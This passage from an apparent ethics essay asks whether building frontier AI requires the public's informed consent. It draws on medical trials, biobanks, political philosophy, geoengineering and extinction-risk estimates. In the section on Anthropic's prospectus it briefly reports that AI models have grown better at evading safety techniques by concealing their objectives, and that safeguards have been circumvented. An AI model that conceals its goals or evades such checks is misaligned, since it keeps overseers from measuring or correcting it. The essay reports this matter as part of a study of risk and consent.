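Testing a risk on yourself first is different from exposing yourself and everyone else at the same time. One member of the President's Council on Bioethics recalled Jesse Lazear, a young doctor who died as an experimental subject during Walter Reed's research on yellow fever. Suppose Lazear had instead released infected mosquitoes over a Cuban town and stayed there himself. He would have shared the townspeople's risk, but they would have had as much reason to be angry as if he had left.

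A researcher's willingness to take a risk also does not show that the risk is reasonable. The same member described the surgeon William Halsted, who tested cocaine as an anaesthetic on himself and his colleagues. Halsted became addicted, and several of the colleagues died.

Sharing the risk answers the accusation that developers care about their own lives and not about other people's. But developers stand to gain more money, influence and scientific fame than most people if things go well. A gamble that looks attractive to the founder of an AI company may look terrible to a farmer who will never own a share in it, even if both would die if the gamble failed.

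### The defence that delay costs lives

Jonas thought that society does not owe people future cures. He admitted that slow progress is grievous for people whose disease has no cure yet, but he thought that society could survive slow progress and might not survive losing the values that stop researchers from using people as they like. His view is a reply to the objection that, if AI is going to cure cancer, people it would have saved will die during every year of caution.

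Someone who simply wants to save as many lives as possible may find this unconvincing, but they could still have reason to delay. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that a new AI system would end all death on the day it arrived, so that 60 million people would die during a one-year delay who would otherwise have lived. If the developers used that year to lower the chance of killing all eight billion people by one percentage point, they would save 80 million lives on average. The delay would break even if it lowered the risk by three quarters of a percentage point, or by less than a tenth of a percentage point if the system would prevent only a tenth of all deaths.

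The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for caution. It would favor going ahead without a pause if pausing would hardly reduce the danger, for instance because the developers would learn little or a more careless company would overtake them. For people who decide the question by counting lives, the dispute is mostly about what the developers could achieve with the extra time.

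Jonas's distinction also gives developers a better defence than the promise of cures, because averting a disaster is not optional. A company might say it needs AI to stop a pandemic, or must stay ahead of a reckless rival. Jonas might take such an argument seriously if the disaster is real and the companies' own race is not its main cause. But even if a real emergency gives people a duty to volunteer, it does not obviously give a company the right to enrol them without their consent.

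Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, argued that modern technology had changed the basis of ethics, and that people with so much power have a duty to seek knowledge to match it. Spending a year finding out what their models might do would help developers meet that duty.

### Whom each reason covers

In this table, the research subject is someone in a drug trial, the chatbot user is a customer the developer may include in its tests, and the bystander never uses AI but would die in a catastrophe.

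| Reason for requiring consent | Research subject | Chatbot user | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons as ends | Yes | Yes, when the developer tests or studies her | Disputed, because the developer endangers her without needing her |
| Preventing deception and coercion | Yes | Yes, when the developer hides its tests | Partly: the companies admit the risk, but she cannot refuse it |
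| Waiving a prior right | Yes, her right over her own body | Yes for private conversations, less clearly for product changes | Only if she has a right not to bear this risk |
| Self-rule | Yes | Partly, since she can often stop using the product | Yes for catastrophe, though other people's plans count too |
| Protection from harm | Yes | Yes, for harms she can judge | Yes, but outside checks would protect her better than consent |
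| Preventing exploitation | Yes, especially if she is poor or ill | Sometimes | Mostly not |
| Public trust | Yes | Yes | Weakly, and only if the companies deserve trust |
| Freedom from arbitrary control | Yes | Partly | Yes, though laws could secure it without her consent |
| Not being reduced to a sample | Yes, unless she makes the purpose her own | Yes, during a test | No, because nobody is studying her |

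## Whether the public could be informed and free to refuse

No AI company has asked the public for informed consent. Premise 4 of the charge is that asking might be pointless anyway, because people could not know what they were agreeing to or could not refuse. In medicine, either problem makes consent invalid.

### Consent to something nobody can predict

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody could consent to a system far more intelligent than people, however honest its developers were. He reasons that people can consent only to what they understand, and that nobody can predict what such a system would do.

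His *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) argues by contradiction that no person can always predict exactly what a superintelligent system will decide. If someone could, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as intelligent as the system. But the system is by definition more intelligent than any person.

On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy said that nobody can write a list of safety checks for a system that invents new physics, because nobody knows what it will invent. An engineer who builds a flight-booking tool, by contrast, can check that it never books a departure later than the date the traveller has to arrive. Yampolskiy had earlier wanted developers to slow down or stop until they had established controls, according to UofL News' *Q&A*. On the podcast he called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence, though he would keep narrow tools,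 such as systems that help cure specific diseases. The ban fits his argument better, since a pause would not help if consent is impossible in principle.

But the proof concerns the system's individual decisions, and consent depends mostly on knowing what results to expect. A chess player who faces a much stronger program can't predict its moves, but she can predict that she will lose. Patients agree to operations without knowing where the surgeon will place each stitch. Yampolskiy is also confident about the result of superintelligence. According to the podcast's host, he puts the odds of AI eventually causing human extinction above 99%. Anyone who believed that would know the most important fact about superintelligence and have an excellent reason to refuse it.

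People also make valid agreements with one another, although people are unpredictable. Two people who marry consent to the marriage, even though neither knows what the other will be like in thirty years. Yampolskiy remarks that nobody has ever created a safe human, since employees steal data and spouses cheat, but he argues that humans have roughly equal power, so a group can control any one of them, whereas no group could control a superintelligence. This is a good reason to fear superintelligence, but it has little to do with ignorance, because it would apply just as well to a system whose every action people could foresee but not prevent.

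### Drug trials and biobanks

In *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016) considered an objection much like Yampolskiy's, that people cannot give informed consent to nanomaterials because the health effects are poorly known. They argued that uncertainty does not rule out consent in principle. Doctors discover unexpected side effects of many drugs after approval, and participants in drug trials accept even more uncertainty than ordinary patients. They thought uncertainty called for an open discussion of possible side effects and the limits of current knowledge.

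The uncertainty is greatest in a first-in-human trial, in which volunteers are the first people to take a drug. In London in 2006, six healthy men received an antibody called TGN1412, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals. Within hours all six were critically ill, though they survived. Nobody had predicted this, but that alone did not prevent the men from agreeing to take a drug untested in people. They had better grounds to complain about the trial's design, because the staff gave the doses only minutes apart, and the last man received his before anyone could see what the drug had done to the first.

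Biobanks store blood samples and health records for studies that nobody has planned yet. They often rely on broad consent, which is permission for a general type of research. About half a million people joined UK Biobank between 2006 and 2010, and the staff who enrolled them could not have listed the studies that would later use their samples. Some ethicists doubt that such consent is informed. Others think that people can knowingly leave the details to an institution if they know roughly what it may do.

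The philosopher Tom Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), suggests that someone can consent to a surprise without knowing even the basic nature of what will happen. In his example, a woman who lets her husband plan a birthday surprise has presumably agreed to a concert or a boat trip, but not to a tattoo. She does not know what he will choose, but they both have a fair idea of the range of possibilities.

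So Yampolskiy asks for too much if he means that people can consent only to what they can predict. An AI company could also state a range. It could say that the results may lie anywhere between cures for major diseases and the death of everyone, and that nobody knows the odds. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. As Häggström (2025) recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, their colleagues' report judged this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The physicists could have explained that danger to anyone in two sentences. (Wartime secrecy prevented it, and the fear turned out to be groundless.)

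The comparison with medical trials is weaker in other respects. Researchers know from many earlier trials that serious harm to healthy volunteers is rare, so even a volunteer taking a new drug has a rough idea of the odds. Nobody has built a superintelligence before, and the people closest to the work disagree widely about the risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. *The Straits Times* (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10%. An ethics committee would stop a drug trial if its staff gave similar estimates of the volunteers' risk of death.

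Trials and biobanks also make ignorance of the risks acceptable by limiting the possible harm. The first volunteers are few, the doctors can stop the trial, and a biobank donor can withdraw her samples from future studies. Most importantly, the risk falls on the volunteer herself. The medical cases therefore support letting someone consent to try an unpredictable AI companion herself, but not letting her accept a risk of extinction on her neighbours' behalf.

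### What Anthropic told investors

The people who run a drug trial at least tell volunteers about the uncertainty. The public can find an unusually full account of the uncertainty about frontier AI in Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026. The company devoted 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages to risk factors, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. SpaceX, a rival, had devoted 38 pages to them.

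ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic attributed its warning of catastrophic or existential risks to concerns that people inside and outside the company had raised. Anthropic described its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour as "incomplete" and acknowledged that people had already got around some of them.

In other passages, Anthropic says it may be unable to find out how safe its models are. Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives. Nolan reports the company's warning that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result". Anthropic also told investors that AI might advance faster than the company could evaluate new models, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

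These are serious admissions, and a drug company that made similar ones on a consent form would probably recruit few volunteers. But the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He has a point, since a reader who learns that "concerns have been raised" would hardly guess that the chief executive's own estimate starts at 10%.

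Anthropic wrote the warnings for prospective investors. On the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company describes the risk factors as things to consider "before buying shares", so the risks are risks to the business. For example, Anthropic says that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and new regulation, which might hurt its results.

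The law gives investors time to consider the prospectus before they buy. Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced the filing that it could not sell the shares until its registration took effect. No comparable rule requires the company to get the public's agreement before it trains its next model. Anyone may read the prospectus for free, and newspapers reported its most alarming parts. A careful reader with no savings may therefore know as much as a shareholder, but only the shareholder has a decision to make with that information.

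As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the best interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Its directors must consider these people's interests but don't have to consult them.

### Disclosure and understanding

According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the risk factors run to about 69,800 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take more than four and a half hours. Most of the public won't read them, and many who do won't understand them.

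Dougherty notes that patients and research participants also regularly fail to understand basic facts that doctors have told them. If valid consent always required them to understand these facts, malpractice would be widespread. That is one reason to require only that people have a rudimentary grasp and a fair chance to learn the rest.

Dougherty starts from what the person asking for consent owes the person giving it. He adapts an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, in which officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian takes a shortcut across the site and is injured. The pedestrian's choice to walk there isn't enough to excuse the officials. Their responsibility also depends on whether they had good reason to dig, took reasonable precautions and publicised the danger. If he was injured because they failed to warn him, his choice does not excuse them. Similarly,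 a surgeon can't rely on a patient's signature if he never mentioned that the operation would cause sterility and the patient would have refused if told.

The principle is less helpful to AI's critics when the missing information would not have changed the user's decision. Suppose a student signs up for a chatbot without hearing about the risk of extinction, but would have signed up anyway because she had an essay due. On Dougherty's view, the company may have been negligent in not telling her, but she can't complain that its silence led her to sign up. Many users would probably have signed up anyway too, since one person's signing up hardly affects the danger.

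Another part of Dougherty's view could give Yampolskiy some support. Dougherty thinks consent can also be invalid because the person was not in a good enough position to decide, even if the other side gave her all the help it could. An AI company could therefore publish everything it knows and still not obtain valid consent. It remains unclear how much a person must know to give valid consent, but first-in-human trials suggest that she need not know everything.

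The example of the waste also suggests that the main responsibility lies with those running the experiment. Taylor complained in *Issues in Science and Technology* that much current regulation makes individuals responsible for AI safety, although they are the subjects of the experiment. The officials would be doing something similar if they left the pit open and told pedestrians to be careful, which would help only those who could take another route.

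### Agreeing to one release or to a series

Even someone who understood the risk of one model would need to know how many more were coming. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to open for a ship and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Most people would say no. A passenger who said yes would have agreed to only one jump, and the driver could not assume that she wanted to jump every bridge on the way to the airport.

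Small risks add up when people repeat them. If each release has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table assumes a risk of 2% per release.

| Number of releases | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 35 | 51% |

Häggström took the 2% figure from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In 2023 Aaronson gave it as the highest total risk of extinction from AI development that he would tolerate, not as an estimate of how dangerous any release is. He called such a limit a person's "Faust parameter", and set his own fairly high because he thought other dangers threatened humanity anyway and AI might help against them. Häggström warns that a company might apply the limit to each new model separately, while its rivals did the same. Keeping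 the total risk from 35 releases to 2% would mean limiting each release to a risk of about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

The risks may not be independent, which could make the total smaller or larger. Suppose there is a 2% chance that every company's safety methods share a hidden flaw that would make the first really powerful model fatal, and that otherwise all the models are safe. If humanity survived the first release, later ones would add no danger, and the total would stay at 2%. But if each model is more capable and harder to control than the last, the risk per release could rise, and the total over 35 releases could exceed 50%.

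In a drug trial with 35 doses, the researchers would have to explain the risks of the whole course. An AI company cannot do the same for AI development, because it does not know what its rivals will release or how many models it will release itself. At most it could ask people to accept its next model, and each time the danger from that model may look small enough to accept.

### Does using AI count as consent?

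Defenders of the companies sometimes reply that people have already agreed by using the products. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and nobody forced them to sign up. The journalist Sigal Samuel rejected this argument in a 2024 Vox essay. She wrote that many users know little about the costs of AI, such as its energy use, and that many use technologies they would rather avoid because they fear falling behind at work. Samuel said she was on the social network X only because journalists are expected to be there.

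Samuel's word for this pressure, "coercion", may be too strong, because nobody threatened her. On one popular account, which Dougherty mentions, a proposal is coercive if refusing it leaves a person worse off than some baseline. A journalist who stays off X is worse off than she would be in a world without X, because she loses work to colleagues who joined, but compared with the world as it is now, she only misses an opportunity. People who disagree about whether she is free to refuse may be disagreeing about the baseline.

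Samuel's best argument applies whether or not people are coerced into using AI. She argued that even if using a particular system amounts to consenting to it, it does not amount to consenting to the larger project of building AI that surpasses people. For example, using a chatbot to translate a letter does not show that someone agrees to that project.

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about governments for centuries. John Locke thought that even someone travelling on a country's roads has tacitly consented to obey its laws while he is there. David Hume replied in 1748 with the example of a man who is carried aboard a ship while asleep and, once at sea, can leave only by jumping overboard and drowning. Staying on board doesn't mean that he freely accepts the captain's authority. Ordering breakfast would commit him to paying for it, but it wouldn't mean that he had agreed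 to the voyage.

Silence can sometimes count as consent. In the 1970s the American philosopher A. John Simmons gave the example of a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, they have all agreed. Simmons worked out what has to be true for this to work:

- The person knows that the situation calls for her consent.
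- She has a reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do it.
- She knows when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for her.

If the chairman had asked objectors to show their dissent by cutting off an arm, the board's silence would have meant nothing.

Someone who opens a chatbot account may well meet the conditions for consenting to the terms of service, since she knows that the company wants her agreement and she can close the page. But she has not consented to the development of superintelligence, because nobody has told her that using the chatbot counts as giving an opinion on it. No company has announced a period for objections or explained how to object. People who have never used AI haven't done anything that could count as agreeing, so the argument that use implies consent does not apply to them.

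### Coupling

Hume's passenger can't refuse the voyage without dying. Many people face a milder version of this problem when companies test technology in public. Mollen argues that such tests share a feature he calls coupling, which means that people can't refuse the test without also giving up an ordinary activity tied to it.

Suppose a firm tests self-driving cars on the road that a woman takes to work by bicycle. She can avoid the test only by avoiding the road. If the firm uses one street, she can make a detour, but if it uses the whole city, she has to stop cycling. The firm has attached a condition to something she was already free to do, even though it has not threatened her. By contrast, someone who declines a drug trial can go on as before.

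A cyclist can at least move to another city, but nobody could avoid a test that changed the climate without leaving Earth. This is why writers on geoengineering (deliberate large-scale changes to the climate) have also struggled with consent.

Mollen concludes that researchers can't uphold informed consent and the right to withdraw in this kind of research without severely altering it. To get every cyclist's consent, a firm would have to close the road to anyone who hadn't agreed, and would then learn little about how its cars behave on an open road. He takes this as a reason to develop new ethical rules for such research, though a stricter critic could argue for forbidding the most dangerous tests.

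A job can require someone to use AI. Suppose an insurance company tells Leila, who handles claims, to draft her letters with a chatbot, and the developer tries out different versions of the chatbot on its business customers. Her employer accepted the developer's terms, and nobody asked her. She can't refuse to take part without risking her job, however carefully she thinks the matter through. As Spruit and colleagues put it, "Reflection cannot compensate for an absence of alternatives." They also identify dependency, personal closeness and shared interests as features of a relationship that affect whether consent is valid. Leila depends on her wages, has never met the developer, and gains little from what it learns about her.

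Her employer may not have much choice either. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* suggests that Anthropic could pay to get Claude into other firms' products, so it may appear in software companies already use "whether you choose it or not". Still, people can undo this sort of coupling. The insurance company could let its staff write their own letters, and the developer could leave workplace accounts out of its tests.

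Tomás is a hypothetical retired farmer who has never used AI. If his hospital uses it to decide which patients to see first, he can accept that or look for another hospital. If his country's courts use it, he has nowhere else to take a dispute. If the risk is a catastrophe that would kill everyone, he can't avoid it whatever he does. His position resembles that of the cyclist with no other road to take, though it isn't coupling in Mollen's sense, because nobody is testing anything on him.

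### What leaving can protect against

The right to withdraw works well against some of the harms of AI. If a chatbot flatters a user or makes her dependent on it, she can end its influence by closing her account, though dependence may make this hard. If she objects to being part of a company's tests, leaving ends that too.

Leaving an AI service is only a partial remedy for a user whose data the company has already used. The company can delete her stored conversations, but if it has trained a model on them, it can't easily remove what the model learned. Similarly, a donor who withdraws from a biobank can't undo the studies that have already used her sample.

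Other harms come from what someone else does with AI. A translator who loses work to a language model does not regain it by cancelling her own subscription. Hugging Face's staff could not have prevented the attack on their machines by declining to use OpenAI's products.

An AI catastrophe is the extreme case of a risk that people can't refuse. A patient in a drug trial can avoid further doses by no longer taking the drug. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on which models exist and what those models, or the people who use them, do. Someone who quit her job and deleted all her accounts to avoid AI would still die in a catastrophe that killed everyone.

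A mass boycott would have more effect than one resignation, but it might not be enough. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could keep training models for some time without any customers. It could not do so forever, because it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. If it ran out of money, its rivals could continue.

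Timing makes withdrawal even harder. In a drug trial, side effects such as dizziness often appear before they become dangerous, so a patient has time to withdraw. Yampolskiy points out that developers used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, but a sufficiently capable system could already be dangerous during the test. The public might therefore have no chance to withdraw before it was too late.

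People have no way to escape a catastrophic risk from AI, which is a better reason than unpredictability to doubt that the public could consent to it. An enthusiast who has read the warnings and gladly accepts the danger may have given up his own right to complain, even though refusing would have changed nothing. But someone who hasn't agreed to the danger has no way to decline it, and staying alive doesn't show that he accepts it. His refusal could protect him only by stopping the developers, which would also decide the matter for the enthusiast.

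## Whether every person on Earth could hold a veto

If the consent rules of a clinic applied to the whole planet, nobody could expose a person to the risks of superintelligence without her permission. One refusal would block the project no matter how many people supported it, so every person on Earth would hold a veto.

### Whom the developers would have to ask

A developer that wanted consent from everyone its test affects would first have to identify them. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who proposed consent as the main standard for judging engineering projects, called this the "consenter identification problem" in 1983. Mollen thinks the problem extends well beyond consent, because a firm that doesn't know whom its test affects also can't let those people withdraw, explain the test to them afterwards or compensate them for injuries.

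Sometimes people disagree about who should have a say. Scientists who plan to release gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population) want to involve the local community, but they disagree about where that community ends. In other cases, it is clear who should have a say, but those people can't be identified in advance. When Uber tested self-driving cars on the roads of Tempe, Arizona, it could not know which pedestrians its cars would meet. In March 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Neither Uber nor the state had told the public about the test.

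Mollen's most extreme example is France's nuclear testing in the Algerian Sahara around 1960. France offered compensation only in 2010, when many victims had died or were hard to trace. Nomads had also melted down contaminated scrap metal from the sites to make jewellery and kitchen utensils, which spread the harm well beyond them.

With AI, how hard it is to identify the people affected depends on the harm. A chatbot company knows its account holders, but nobody has a list of the translators who will lose work or the litigants whose cases will suffer from invented citations. Extinction is simpler in one respect, since it would affect everyone alive and there would be no dispute over whom to include.

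But many of those people could not answer, because about a quarter of the world's 8.2 billion people are under 15. Parents usually make medical decisions for their children, but review boards seldom let them accept more than a small risk unless the child may benefit. Parents might also disagree about AI, if the mother says it could one day cure their daughter and the father thinks it is more likely to kill her.

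People who don't exist yet can't give or refuse consent, so a project with long-term effects could never meet a requirement to get it, as the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong notes in *Consenting to Geoengineering*. A guardian could speak for them, but two honest guardians might disagree about whether the new medicines future people would gain justify the risk that humanity dies out and they never live.

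### Hansson's argument

Suppose the developers could somehow reach everyone who is able to answer. Sven Ove Hansson, whose strict definition of an experiment excludes most new technology, argued in 2006 that informed consent still would not fit projects that affect people as a group. The core of his argument has these steps:

1. Anyone who asks for informed consent must accept a refusal. In medicine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this lets one non-expert block an intervention "even against the will of many".
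2. A patient's refusal stops only her own treatment. When a project puts a whole population at risk, nobody can exempt one member of it, so the only way to respect her refusal is to stop the project.
3. The people in charge must therefore either let each person stop the project or go ahead despite some refusals.
4. If each person can stop it, hardly any project that affects many people will survive.
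5. If they go ahead anyway, they do not have informed consent, because their procedure, in words that Häggström quotes from Hansson, "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".
6. So informed consent is the wrong standard for such projects.

Step 2 is true of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, but not of every collective risk. Someone who objects to fluoride in the tap water, for example, can buy bottled water.

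Step 4 matters only if stopping nearly every large project would be unacceptable. Two years earlier, Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, had described life under a rule of actual consent. You could forbid him to drive in your town, and he could forbid you to heat your house with coal, until everyone had blocked everyone else in "a society of stalemates". Most people would agree that this is intolerable. But a critic of AI may accept this and reply that driving to work is a poor guide to risking every human life. The argument shows that universal consent can't be a general rule for technology, but it doesn't settle whether any particular project may go ahead without it.

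In 2006, Hansson raised another objection, which he considered more important than the veto. People giving informed consent can only accept or reject a plan that someone else has finished, and they have no part in working out the alternatives. Many people might want Yampolskiy's narrow medical tools and no general superintelligence, but they couldn't say so on a form that covered only a company's next model.

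He still thought that informed consent might suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees. His argument doesn't excuse hidden testing, because a chatbot company can leave one user out of an experiment and still run it on the others.

### The odds that everyone agrees

Let *q* be the chance that any one person refuses, and *N* the number of people. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is (1 − *q*)ᴺ, which is very close to e^(−*qN*) when *q* is tiny. The table uses a population of 8.2 billion.

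| Chance that each person refuses | Expected refusals | Chance that everyone agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,200 | Practically zero |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10 billion | Fewer than 1 | 44% |
| 1 in 100 billion | Fewer than 1 | 92% |

A refusal rate of one in a billion is lower than the rate at which people tick the wrong box on a form by mistake. For an even chance that everyone on Earth would consent, the refusal rate would have to be lower still, at one in 12 billion.

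The difficulty comes from both the size of the group and the rule that one refusal stops everything. If each person had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, a city of a million people would agree unanimously 99.9% of the time. A drug trial does not need unanimity, so if one patient in a thousand refuses, the doctors enrol the other 999.

People don't decide independently, because they read the same news and talk to one another. If refusals cluster, the chance of unanimity could be higher than the table shows. This makes no difference for frontier AI, because some people have already refused. Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, and MIRI's website has a form for declining, on which one sincere signature would be enough to prevent unanimity.

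Some refusals would also be insincere. Someone who was happy for the project to go ahead could withhold consent until the company paid them, and the more valuable the project, the more they could demand. Builders sometimes face this problem with the last homeowner on a site, and an AI company would face it with everyone on Earth.

### A veto over catastrophes only

Hansson's examples are cars and coal, so a critic can give up the veto over ordinary technology and keep it for projects that might kill everyone. Railways, smartphones and most uses of chatbots would then need nobody's consent. This is a reasonable distinction because the government can buy someone's house or build a noise barrier if a new motorway ruins her sleep, but if a project killed everyone, nobody would be left to make amends or receive them.

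The critic then has to say which risks count, because almost anything carries a tiny chance of catastrophe. Häggström points out that even crossing a street could set off events that end in disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He would not worry about an AI model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. A one-in-a-million chance is harder to dismiss, since it means 8,000 deaths on average among eight billion people, although he is wary of calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

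Robert Nozick observed that if stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, a theory of rights has no lower limit on the harms it covers. Hansson concludes that such a theory also gives no way to set a lower limit on their probability. Steigleder complains in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to work out which risks are acceptable, given people's rights, are still only sketches.

A conventional risk limit might work. For ordinary lethal risks, the most common proposals set the level of concern at a one in 100,000 or one in a million chance of death. But someone would still have to estimate that chance for each AI model, and MIRI and the AI companies would give very different figures.

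A worse difficulty is that stopping can also be catastrophic. Suppose an asteroid has an even chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone. A nuclear explosion would almost certainly deflect it, but would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending it straight at us. Because this plan carries a catastrophic risk, any one person could veto it and leave everyone else with even odds of death. A rule that allows this can't be right as it stands, even if frontier AI is nothing like the explosion.

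Another option is to give fewer people a veto. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses AI chips that run only under rules accepted by a group of approvers, any one of whom might be able to halt the industry. It suggests that this could be an advantage, because AI development has potentially existential implications and would need the agreement of all the major stakeholders. The veto might cover chips used for research but not those that run existing products. If ten governments each had a 90% chance of agreeing, all ten would agree about a third of the time, which is much better than 0.03%. However, major states would probably not accept being excluded indefinitely from frontier research, and people whose governments agreed would have no veto themselves.

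If each of the eight billion people on Earth could veto catastrophic risks, the veto would be a ban, because somebody would refuse. Yampolskiy would welcome a ban, but he can argue for one directly from the size of the danger. Someone who doubts the danger is that great has little reason to accept a rule that guarantees a ban.

### Whether stopping needs permission too

In a clinic, doing nothing is the default, so if a patient doesn't answer a request for consent, the doctor leaves her alone. Critics of AI can similarly argue that only building superintelligence needs permission, because people already live without it.

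Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, denies that this default is safe. Bostrom is a philosopher whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the risk of extinction from AI. He points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and thinks superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation could kill her immediately, but without it the disease will kill her.

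His simplest model counts only people who are alive now. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching the system has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

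or when *x* is below about 97%. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit falls to 33%. When Bostrom lets developers reduce the risk by waiting, his model often recommends a delay, usually of less than ten years.

Younger and older people have conflicting interests that these averages don't show. Suppose success would add just 20 years to everyone's life. A 20-year-old woman who expects to live another 60 years would gain on average only if the risk were below 25%. An 80-year-old man who expects to live another eight would gain on average at any risk below 71%. At a risk of 50%, he has good reason to want the launch and she has good reason to forbid it, even if both care only about how long they will live.

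The comparison with surgery doesn't help a company that has not asked anyone, either. A heart patient decides about her own operation, whereas a surgeon who operated on a whole ward without asking, because the average patient would live longer, would go to prison. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks most people would find even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 outrageous if someone asked them to take it for a chance of living to 1,000. Häggström is guessing at other people's preferences, but Bostrom also assumes preferences in his model rather than measuring them.

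Building AI may require people's consent in a way that stopping does not. Suppose Inês is dying of a lung disease, and a laboratory in her town is developing a cure from a live virus that might escape and kill her neighbours. If the laboratory gives up, she loses her best hope, but it doesn't need her permission to stop, just as it wouldn't have needed her permission never to start. The neighbours have a stronger claim, because if the virus escaped and killed them, the laboratory would be responsible for their deaths.

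The difference is smaller when the government forces the laboratory to close. The laboratory and Inês both want to continue, and the government is interfering with them. Most people think it may do so if the danger is serious, but it owes Inês a better reason than one neighbour's objection to a one-in-a-trillion risk. Treating "don't build" as the default therefore puts the burden of proof on the developers without giving each neighbour a veto.

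The default also fits the next model better than the current ones. A blind person who already relies on an AI system to read to her would lose that help if the developer switched it off.

### Risks within a fair system

Hansson had proposed a replacement for consent in the same 2004 article. He begins with a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, and asks what could override it. He tries five rules:

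1. The benefits must outweigh the risk. This would let a factory endanger Ms Smith for the profit of people she has never met.
2. The benefits to the person at risk must outweigh it. Other people's driving in Stockholm does Hansson no good, so under this rule he could forbid it.
3. People may also share a risk if sharing it benefits each of them. Everyone may then drive, but nobody may exchange one kind of risk for another.
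4. The risk must belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. You may live near a factory whose product you never buy, while one of that product's buyers lives near the factory that makes what you need.
5. The system must also be fair. Rule 4 would accept a society in which a lower class did all the dangerous work and was barely better off than outside society altogether.

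He provisionally settles on "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". This gives nobody a veto, but a company can't simply add up benefits across the population and has to justify exposing Ms Smith in particular.

Tomás, the retired farmer who never uses AI, would have to gain enough from it to outweigh his share of the risk. If the risk is one in a million, cheaper medicine might be enough. If it is above 10%, as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger believes, almost no benefit could be enough, unless Tomás is already dying of something AI is likely to cure.

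A person with a veto would also need a fair share of the gains. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a household that can stop AI development at some cost to itself. The household fears that AI will make it poorer, and it can't buy the assets that would protect it, such as founders' stakes and shares in private companies. If it dislikes risk enough, it uses its veto even when development would benefit society as a whole. If it could buy those assets, it would let development continue.

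Some refusals may therefore be objections to the terms, and better terms could end them. The model is less informative about people who refuse because they don't want to die. A higher chance of extinction weakens the household's motive for a veto, because the model assigns extinction a value of zero and the motive comes from futures in which the household survives but loses out. A share portfolio would not help the household in futures where it doesn't survive.

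The idea of exchanging risks is also harder to apply to extinction. Hansson notes that minimising expected deaths is a sensible policy for road accidents, where luck evens out over many cases, but that nothing could even out a nuclear war. His fair system differs from that policy, but it also depends on society lasting long enough for people to get something in return for the risks they bear.

### Consent to changing the climate

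Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere, and nobody could opt out of it. Häggström calls it perhaps the closest analogy in the literature to deploying superhuman AI.

Wong gives two reasons to ask for consent to such a project. Consent could make the decision legitimate, and it could justify putting particular people at risk. He focuses on legitimacy and compares three kinds of consent.

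Explicit consent is the kind a patient gives. The Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines for geoengineering research, say researchers should "ideally" obtain it, but Wong thinks getting it from everyone is practically impossible.

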